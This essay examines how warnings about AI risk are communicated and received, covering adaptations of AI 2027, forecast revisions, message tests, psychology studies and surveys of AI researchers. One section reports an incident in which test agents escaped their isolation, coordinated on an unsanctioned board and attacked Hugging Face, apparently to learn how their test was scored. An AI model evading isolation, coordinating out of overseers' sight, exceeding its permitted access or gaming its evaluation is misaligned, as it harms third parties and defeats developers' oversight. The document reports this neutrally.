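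The scenario then appeared in other formats, including a two-episode audio edition, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed the story on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, and Michaël Trazzi cut clips from interviews with Kokotajlo. Drew Spartz made an animated video, and AI in Context released a filmed one, *We're not ready for superintelligence* (Floyd, 2025), in July.

| Version | Kept | Dropped | Added |
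|---|---|---|---|
| Audio edition | The story | Panel of figures, links to supplements | A narrator |
| Podcast interviews | Outline and main reasons | Much of the detail | The authors' doubts and their answers to questions |
| Spartz's animation | Sequence of events | Full workings of the forecasts | Moving timeline, music |
| AI in Context video | Sequence of events | Full workings and, according to a critic, major caveats | Presenter, board-game pieces, steps for viewers to take |
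| Clips | One or two points | Nearly all the context | Viewers who would not sit through an interview |

The video's steps for viewers changed the scenario's purpose by adding a call to action to a forecast written for readers to debate. Links to organisations that accept the forecast's premises fit awkwardly with an invitation to dispute them.

Far more people heard of the scenario than built on it. Lifland was disappointed that so little good work followed, given the attention, and found the submitted alternative scenarios less exciting than he had hoped. Some of the most useful responses came from critics who had studied the supplements. Peter Johnson pointed out problems with the forecast of dates without writing a long post. The blogger titotal published a detailed critique, and the authors changed parts of their model and paid him $500, but they rejected his view that the exercise had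 little value.

### Missing caveats and a missing argument

Like most retellings, the AI in Context video kept the story and left out the calculations, which contain much of the supporting argument. A film-maker can therefore follow the scenario accurately and still give viewers few reasons to believe it. Matt Reardon's main criticism was that the video made no argument. He thought the channel's second video, about Grok, did better.

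The forum commenter said two other caveats were missing besides the scenario's dependence on its authors' judgement. The first is that, according to critics, the authors' choices in building the model largely determine its result, whatever data they use. The second is that the forecast relies heavily on measurements of how long a task AI can complete, made by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, using a method that other researchers have disputed.

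The commenter also thought the video implied that most experts agreed with the scenario. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought it unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would lead to human-level general AI. The survey covered methods rather than dates, so it is stronger evidence against the implied agreement than against the scenario.

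In their retrospective, the makers listed "too speculative" and "fear-mongering" among viewers' complaints but didn't respond to either. Their next long video answered these complaints better. 80,000 Hours explained in 2026 that the first two videos had been "circling around the central message", and that the team now wanted to go through "the whole argument, or at least one whole argument", for worrying that people could lose control of AI.

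The new video adapts the story in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and explains the book's reasoning. The team interviewed Soares for five hours. The video also includes other views of the book, from a member of Congress, a former White House adviser and Patel, and tells viewers where the team disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares. These additions address much of what the critics had asked for.

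Viewers' comments show how hard it is to serve two audiences with one video. One viewer thought the video might be too technical for the general public, and another thought it did not make clear what Sable, the AI in the story, was doing or why. A third asked when the team would release the full interview with Soares. Publishing the full recording, ideally with a transcript, could have served people already interested in the subject without lengthening the main video.

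The accuracy of a text's popular version matters to specialists because critics often respond to that version. In Increments' *Disbelieving AI 2027*, for example, two sceptical podcasters reacted to the AI in Context video. A caveat that appears only in the original text will not help in a debate about the video.

### Forecasts that changed after the videos came out

The date in the scenario's title caused the most persistent misunderstanding. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI (their mode), but the date by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance (their median) was later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance by the end of 2026, then 20 per cent for 2027, 15 per cent for 2028 and 10 per cent for 2029. The mode is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50 per cent.

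In November 2025 the authors added a dated note about this to the scenario's front page. Several newspapers still got it wrong soon afterwards, when the team released a new forecasting model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the Guardian and others compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look larger than it was. The newspapers also attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo.

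The team accepted some responsibility because it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It changed the figures its website shows first and published a history of both men's forecasts going back to 2018. The figures in this table through January 2026 come from that history.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
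| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier than in January | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | Little changed | Little changed |

The team uses "human-level" loosely for AI that can match or outdo the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.

The error spread further than the correction. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon") is a Romanian report based on The Guardian's story. It mentions that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate but still contrasts it with the new dates. A Romanian reader would have to find an English-language blog to learn what was wrong with the comparison.

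By April the news of a delay was also out of date. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that its developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than do without it. The reasons for the change included new METR measurements and rapid growth in the use of coding agents.

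The team also checked the original scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75 per cent in a dated note. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged that China had apparently not merged its AI projects, although the scenario predicted it would. They also called public salience their largest error, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure of it.

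The August update corrected a less visible ambiguity. The supplements had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, but some authors had assumed that nobody would. All the forecasts now describe what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. Anyone using the dates to plan for a world with regulation has to adjust them for any slowdown.

Text can be out of date too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the gap between Chinese and leading American models at about seven months on AI Futures Project's blog, but at four in a forum copy. The blog post was probably edited after someone made the copy, so it is safer to cite the original and the date of reading. In the AXRP interview, published in August, Lifland still gave Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder as 2029, the figure from before the April update. He warned listeners that the team's actual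 forecasts might be somewhat shorter.

The AI in Context video still has its original footage from July 2025. It had more than 10 million views by early 2026, and the scenario's website links to it from the same page as the clarifying note. Someone who watches the video now sees a forecast that its authors have since revised several times. The video's title is less dated than the scenario's because it contains no year. A note below the video could link to the latest forecasts, although most viewers would not read it.

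### The Hugging Face reports

A hacking incident that made the news in summer 2026 shows a different loss of detail. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published its own.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

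AFP's headline was "Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report", and Fortune called the incident a "rogue AI attack" in its headline. AFP's number matches METR's, but its headline omits the roughly 500 other agents that stayed out of the attack. A researcher would want to know what distinguished the two groups. The word "rogue" also doesn't convey the agents' motive. They were trying to understand their scoring, which raises questions about how developers design tests.

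These headlines were reasonable for newspapers, whose readers mainly needed to know that the attack had happened. A policy adviser would need METR's report, and OpenAI's for the company's own account. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, but readers had to wait about five more weeks for METR's analysis.

### What video and audio can add

Specialists may also learn from formats they would not cite. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi describes what he got from each version of *AI 2027*. Patel's interview gave him a first intuition. He then read the full text while listening to the recording and grasped many more details and nuances. Spartz's animation and music made him feel the scenario, and the board-game pieces in the AI in Context video made it more concrete. He absorbed the main points more deeply while cutting clips from interviews with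 Kokotajlo.

This is the recollection of one person, who makes videos about AI safety himself. He had already learned from the earlier versions by the time he reached each later one, so he can't tell how much he would have learned from reading the text twice. The recording may have added little, since listening while reading had only a trivial benefit in experiments. Choosing clips, however, requires deciding what matters in an argument, which is closer to studying than to watching.

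Still, Trazzi's order makes sense for a long and difficult text. A busy researcher can learn from a podcast whether the text is worth reading and which parts its authors are least sure of. A video may help them remember the sequence of events afterwards. Neither format gives them the evidence, and Trazzi admits that after all these versions he still misses much of the background research.

He also doubts that retelling the same idea is worth as much as presenting a new one. His example is *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film by Suzy Shepherd with an original screenplay about the dangers of AI. He thinks that if someone watched it and five videos about *AI 2027*, Shepherd's film would change their mind much more than the average video among the five. If he is right, a creator who wants to help people already familiar with *AI 2027* could explain one of its supporting forecasts instead of telling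 the story again.

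## What different parts of the public respond to

A warning about AI seems to change more minds among people hearing it for the first time. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that language models may understand human values better than other kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

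About 180 people came. Of these, 129 filled in a survey beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the answers of 89 people who did both. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
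|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The last row covers ten self-described experts. Two of them lowered their estimates, which could easily be chance. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to engage with the objections.

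People who knew less about the subject began with estimates similar to those of people who knew more, but tended to give higher ones by the end of the evening. Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. That is a good result for a campaign that wants to raise awareness, but less reassuring for anyone who cares about accurate communication, because an hour is a short time in which to become so much surer about a disputed forecast.

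This was an unusual audience. Its average estimate before Soares spoke was 50.5 per cent, while the median AI researcher gave 5 per cent to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Ninety-three per cent of the audience already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a poll that year and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

The study had no control group at a different talk and no follow-up survey a month later. Soares both gave the talk and co-authored the study. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early, the results overstate the talk's effect. The question about familiarity came only at the end, when some people who had just heard a striking new argument may have decided that they had known little before. That would make newcomers look easier to persuade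 than they are.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Campaigners disagree about what to tell people who haven't chosen to attend a talk about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Seismic Foundation et al., November 2025) argues that campaigns should start with harms people can picture in their own lives, particularly harms to jobs and children.

In June 2025, Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Fifty-seven per cent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs, and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. But respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

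In October the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, so they saw each message three or four times on average. For each question, they picked the message that would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and the one that would do least.

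Messages about jobs scored best. Messages about children came second and had the most consistent scores, and those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents were more likely to pick messages about the other three themes as the weakest, and existential risk came last. The abstract overstates this result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. In the results section, it came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

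This technique, called maximum difference scaling, measures relative preference. It stops people from rating everything highly, but one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. Someone might find a message about extinction fairly persuasive and still choose the one about jobs every time. Everyone in the test saw messages, so the scores don't measure the effect of seeing a message compared with seeing none, as a randomised experiment with a control group would. Respondents also only predicted what would make them act. To test what actually makes people act, the researchers could show each person one message or none and count how many sign a real petition.

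Three messages is also a small sample for a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the theme's average. Without it, the average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as strongest and weakest about equally often. One poorly worded message could have lowered the existential risk theme's average in the same way, though the researchers found that a message's theme generally mattered more than its style.

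Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about the winning theme, jobs, but they rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. They also repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides the news had linked to chatbots. Children may therefore be a safer subject than jobs for a campaign that wants signatures.

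Google searches followed a similar pattern. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply after each of these deaths, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until coverage of Raine's death in August 2025. The 2023 extinction statement had produced only a small peak in searches for "AI extinction". The paper acknowledges that search data are volatile and a limited guide to whether people will stay involved.

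The message test took place before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. Until then, campaigners had few real events to cite when they talked about losing control of AI, so the same messages might do better now.

### Two receptive segments

The paper also recommends whom to address. In the five-country survey, respondents placed themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements. The analysts put the answers on a common scale and combined questions with correlated answers into a smaller set of indices. A statistical model then sorted people into 20 clusters based on these indices. The model treats each cluster as a cloud of points with its own centre and shape, and assigns each person to the cluster most likely to have produced their answers.

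The analysts identified five clusters of people who were more worried about AI or felt their jobs were exposed to it, and who were also more likely to take civic action. The paper focuses on two of them.

| | Tech-Positive Urbanites | World Guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number in the five countries | 20.2 million | 31.2 million |
| Typical member | Highly educated, in a mid-level office job that is often technical | Better off, slightly older, socially progressive |
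| Attitude to AI | Use it keenly, and trust it more than most people do | Mistrust its developers; 60% think there is too little regulation |
| Main worry | Their own job and finances | Future generations and the wider world |
| Usual civic action | Protests and other campaigning | Voting and petitions |

Tech-Positive Urbanites are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. This makes them a natural audience for creators who already post about using AI at work.

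The World Guardians fit the paper's argument less well. They do not think their own jobs are especially vulnerable, but they worry about other people. Fifty-seven per cent are concerned about AI making decisions in war, and 54 per cent are concerned about it making decisions in politics. They might respond well to an argument about humanity's future. The message test can't show whether they would, because it used a separate sample and the paper gives no message scores for either segment. The paper calls both segments receptive because of their stated worries and habits.

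### Whether talk of death puts people off

The paper gives three psychological reasons to expect warnings of extinction to fail. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more with information that relates to them. The first reason is the most specific to extinction, but the evidence for it is in doubt.

Terror management theory holds that people reminded of death defend their beliefs and self-esteem more strongly. In a typical experiment, one group writes about dying and another about something dull or unpleasant, such as dental pain. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that criticises their country. If the theory is right, the group that wrote about dying will judge the essay's author more harshly.

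Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, ran five studies of this kind in the United States and could not reproduce the effect. The first is the closest to a message about AI because 47 participants wrote about all human life suddenly coming to an end. Another 55 wrote about their own death, and the remaining 101 wrote about losing their friends and family or about dental pain. On a seven-point scale, the people who wrote about their own death gave the essay's author an average of 3.55, and everyone else gave 3.56. Writing about the end of humanity made no clear difference compared with writing about dental pain. In one further analysis, the extinction group appeared harsher than the group who wrote about their own death, but this was a borderline result among many tests.

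Larger projects have had similar trouble. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues) repeated a well-known 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 people in 21 laboratories. The effect was 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, whether or not the original researchers had helped. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined a related prediction, that a reminder of death pushes people towards whichever social norm is on their mind. The average effect across 64 results was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates corrected for publication bias and flexible analysis ranged from −0.36 to 0.15.

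Part of the theory has held up better. *Registered Replication Report* describes a study by 22 laboratories in 11 countries, with 3,447 participants, which confirmed that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. Treger and colleagues don't reject the theory, and they point out that online recruitment may have weakened their results. A warning about extinction may well make people think about dying, but there is little sound evidence that they will then dismiss the warning. Research on fear appeals also hasn't shown that frightening people reliably backfires.

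*From Catastrophic to Concrete* acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. Underestimating exponential growth would also hurt a campaign about jobs just as much, since people who expect slow progress will not expect to lose their jobs soon. The third reason fits the message test best. People seem to care more about an AI that might replace them than about one in a story, at least when they have to choose between the two in a survey.

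### MIRI's case for bluntness

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that campaigners should say what they believe, for three reasons. First, many other organisations already offer a weaker version of the message, although many of their staff agree with MIRI in private. Second, audiences are tired of ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI thinks governments will not order the international halt it wants unless they understand that everyone will die without one.

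A former English teacher who joined MIRI's communications team set out its rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. Staff don't demand a halt in the hope of settling for milder regulation, hide their aims, or use arguments they know to be weak. The writer admits that the rules slow the team down, and worries that readers used to marketing will look for hidden motives anyway.

Soares makes the most detailed case for speaking about the danger without embarrassment in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, written before the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks listeners pick up on embarrassment, so a speaker who treats the danger as a shameful fringe belief invites them to see it that way too. At one dinner with an elected official, he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that AI might help Iran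 with nuclear material. The official replied with a greater worry, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, possibly starting within three years.

His other evidence is the praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few famous people replied to unsolicited emails, and most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. The high response rate came from people he and Yudkowsky could reach through a personal connection. The endorsements show that some eminent people will publicly support a blunt warning, but they are weak evidence about the public.

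Soares and a friend who helped write SB 1047, a California bill, also disagree about why it failed. As Soares describes it, the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares had wanted it to be explicit about extinction, and thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. He reasons that people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and that politicians can sense when a request doesn't match the stated fear. He accepts that the defeat fits both explanations.

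Soares uses "courage" to mean the content of a message, not its tone, and he acknowledges that arrogance and overconfidence can cause a backlash. Some readers who share MIRI's worries think its content is also overconfident. One commenter on *Communications in Hard Mode* argued that experts disagree widely about the danger, and that even a 50 per cent chance of everyone dying would alarm most people. The commenter thought that claiming more certainty makes MIRI less credible and easier for opponents to mock. A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that MIRI speaks only for itself and does not claim to represent a consensus.

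A speaker can follow the commenter's proposal and still be blunt. They can say "I think this will probably kill us, and many experts think I'm wrong" without concealing anything.

A harder problem for MIRI's approach is that few members of the general public treat AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent expected extinction and did not name AI, only about 2 per cent did both. Expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to voters' priorities. On these rounded figures, roughly 7 per cent of those who expected it put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 per cent of other voters.

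Seismic would expect this result. MIRI could answer that people who choose "likely" in a poll don't understand the claim the way MIRI wants policymakers to. Soares draws his evidence mostly from officials and prominent readers, while Seismic tested ordinary Americans, so each may be right about its own audience.

### Three routes to existential risk

Creators have to decide how to bring up the subject. Lens Academy's founder describes three routes.

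| Route | Example | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open with extinction | AI in Context, Species | Viewers hear the claim itself | Uninterested people never click |
| Start from an everyday worry and move on | A video that begins with job losses | Viewers already care about the starting point | The second half never comes, or feels like a trick |
| Mention AI risk occasionally to an audience gathered for something else | A science or commentary channel | Reaches people who would not look for the subject | Viewers forget a passing mention, or resent it |

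The second route needs a link between the worry and extinction. A creator can make that link within a few minutes in the same video, or alternate introductory videos with videos about extinction. Different channels can also cover the two topics, as long as the one about everyday harms sometimes mentions the larger danger. The founder does not know which approach works best. Introductory videos will probably get more views, but the founder warns creators not to conclude that these videos are more effective, since their purpose is to lead some viewers to the videos about extinction.

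A 2026 test supports the second route. In July and August, Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about each message as they heard it. The most effective case for safety rules worked with both sexes and both ideologies. It began with current problems, including jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy, then moved to the Hugging Face attack and ended with future catastrophe.

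The hacking incident adds a step that Seismic's messages lacked in 2025. Listeners can go from a chatbot harming a teenager to an AI system deceiving its makers, and then to one that nobody can stop, without having to get from the first to the last in one step. But a dial only records how people feel while they listen, and focus groups are too small to show how the public would react. Testing the same three parts in a different order on several hundred people would be useful.

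The founder and Seismic disagree about whether creators need to get audiences to care about existential risk. The founder doubts that attention to everyday harms will reduce that risk unless people go on to care about it and act on it. Seismic's *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that this isn't necessary, because public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help with more dangerous systems. It compares this to how separate concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became a single issue, "the environment".

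According to the paper, governments might stop at age limits for chatbots. This is the weak point of the indirect route, particularly for people who agree with MIRI that only a halt would be enough. A campaign could reduce the risk by asking for independent tests from the start, so that even supporters who care only about children sign a demand that goes beyond child safety.

MIRI's rule against hidden aims allows the second route. A creator can begin with job losses if they think job losses matter, but not if they are only pretending to care about jobs in order to talk about extinction.

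The third route suits creators with an existing audience, such as those ControlAI sponsors. The founder suggests introducing the subject slowly and accepting that some followers will leave. A creator whose old videos did nothing about AI risk can lose followers and still do more good than before. But the creator's own opinion may come across more clearly than the warning, as with Hank Green's doubts about extinction.

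### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics object to the first route because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of "actual risks". The philosophical dispute over which dangers are real is hard to settle, but researchers can test the claim about attention.

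In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. All three took place in 2024 in the United States, except that half of the second was run in Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed mainly in content.

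The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines.

| What participants judged | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm if it happened (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

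*\* Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A dash means the researchers reported no such result.*

The last three rows give little evidence that extinction stories distract people from AI's immediate harms, which would appear as clear negative numbers. The only such number is the −0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In Study 1, people who read about existential risks became slightly more inclined to think that AI could also cause immediate harm.

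Participants consistently considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two as about equal, even though existential harms include the destruction of humanity. Perhaps they didn't believe in the existential outcomes enough to imagine them.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the finding as an example of a general pattern in which people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry more about others. It also notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" on social media, so she seems unlikely to have favoured the result that extinction warnings don't distract people from other dangers.

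The experiments don't fully answer the critics, because they measured only what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. A newspaper with room for one AI story, or a minister with time for one bill, may still have to choose between the two kinds of danger.

In a newer study of longer warnings, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. After reading it, participants had a less positive view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety tests could prevent harm. The result for beliefs about losing control of AI was inconclusive, although such texts address those beliefs most directly.

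The first of these changes is the most reliable because participants answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about safety tests and loss of control were different the second time, which may explain some of any change in the answers. The 718 other participants took the same surveys after reading neutral texts, so the researchers could have used their answers to check this, but they compared the Doomsday group only with its own earlier answers.

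Those 718 people took part in the main experiment, which compared descriptions of AI in human terms, such as systems that "think" and "make decisions", with plainer versions. The wording had little or no effect on their opinions. A creator can therefore describe a chatbot without suggesting that it has a mind, with little risk of weakening the message, at least over a single reading.

### Age, sex, income, party and country

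Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 Americans in March whether they were optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI. Overall, 44 per cent were optimistic and 41 per cent pessimistic.

| Group | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 48% | 39% |
| Women | 40% | 43% |
| Aged 18–34 | 47% | 36% |
| Aged 65 and over | 41% | 44% |
| White, with a college degree | 46% | 44% |
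| White, without a college degree | 41% | 43% |
| Black | 47% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 46% | 36% |
| Asian | 48% | 36% |

In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF accuses Blue Rose of asking leading questions to find out which claims about AI would move voters towards the Democrats. This objection is a reason for caution about the survey's tests of political messages. But the survey's question about optimism is neutral, and ITIF accepts that people's economic worries are real.

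The differences are modest. Even in the most optimistic groups, at least a third of people were pessimistic, so a creator can't infer much about a viewer's opinion of AI from age or sex alone. General optimism also doesn't predict particular fears well. In the same month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that the youngest adults, Generation Z, were the most pessimistic about this. Many young people apparently like the technology but expect it to make finding work harder.

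Age also affected which messages people preferred in Seismic's test. Americans aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs, which the researchers attribute to concern for grandchildren. People aged 25 to 34 were the most receptive to messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Women rated messages about children particularly highly. People without children also ranked that theme second, so its appeal isn't limited to parents. With 1,063 respondents divided into many groups, some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

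In Seismic's five-country survey, women and people on lower incomes were more concerned than average about AI's negative effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests that people who already think the system works against them see AI as one more part of it. That fits a result in the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, where the two statements about AI with the highest net agreement among American voters were both populist. One described AI as serving "a rich and powerful elite" at the expense of working people. By contrast, 32 per cent agreed and 31 per cent disagreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created.

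Survey respondents tend to agree with forceful statements, so these figures probably exaggerate how populist voters are about AI. A campaign that uses such language may also attract supporters who want to punish technology companies and have no interest in how dangerous models are tested.

Party seems to matter less for AI than for many other issues. The sequence that did best in the Engagious groups worked with both liberals and conservatives. In Seismic's test, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so a creator with a conservative audience might try national security as the everyday worry. But the details of the example can change the response. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* found that voters leaned against using AI in war in general, but answered differently when the question described AI processing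 data on military targets.

Europeans seem more relaxed than Americans about AI at work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites a 2025 Eurobarometer summary in which more than 60 per cent viewed AI and robots in the workplace positively, though 84 per cent wanted them carefully managed. It also cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71 per cent of Americans feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently. The questions differed, but stronger employment protection in much of Europe could explain part of the gap. If so, creators may find job losses a less effective opening in Germany than in the United States.

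Seismic ran its message test only in the United States, and Engagious drew its groups from American conservatives and liberals. A campaigner in Poland can at least use the five-country survey to see what Poles worry about. Neither the survey nor the message test covered East Africa, where Janet Oganah's viewers live, so she has to rely on their comments and her own experiments.

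## What researchers, policymakers and possible recruits need

Some audiences are too small to show up in an opinion poll but make important decisions. AI researchers choose which problems to work on, legislators decide what companies may do, and a student who takes up AI safety may spend a career on it. *[$20K In Prizes] AI Safety Arguments Competition*, an early contest for short arguments, asked for entries suited to policymakers, technology executives and machine-learning researchers. It warned that policymakers may lack the background for technical details and may care more about the effects on society.

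### What AI researchers already know

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year's professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Most of the 1,090 people invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Only about one in ten took part, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

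Participants rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety.

| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Knew a little | Knew only the name, or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 19% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI with very different goals may seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 21% | 16% | 63% |
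| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 15% | 77% |

The paper's abstract gives 21 per cent as the share of researchers who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Quoting the abstract therefore makes researchers seem less informed than they are.

The gap in knowledge that Field calls striking looks less so beside the answers about ordinary machine learning. Forty-three per cent knew little more than the name of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory. Researchers specialise, and they can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Fifty-one per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the definition of instrumental convergence.

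Opinions fell into two loose clusters. Some participants saw AI as a tool that people can switch off, and others saw future AI as an agent that might resist. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. A campaigner who quotes only the 77 per cent leaves out a lot of disagreement.

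People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research, and that communicators should begin by explaining the concepts. This may be partly right, but people who already worry about losing control of AI are also more likely to look the terms up.

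The sample also included only a few AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their work. The published average answers for this group could all have come from seven people, so the contrast between safety researchers and everyone else seems to depend on about seven people, most of them from one fellowship in Cambridge.

### What researchers like to read

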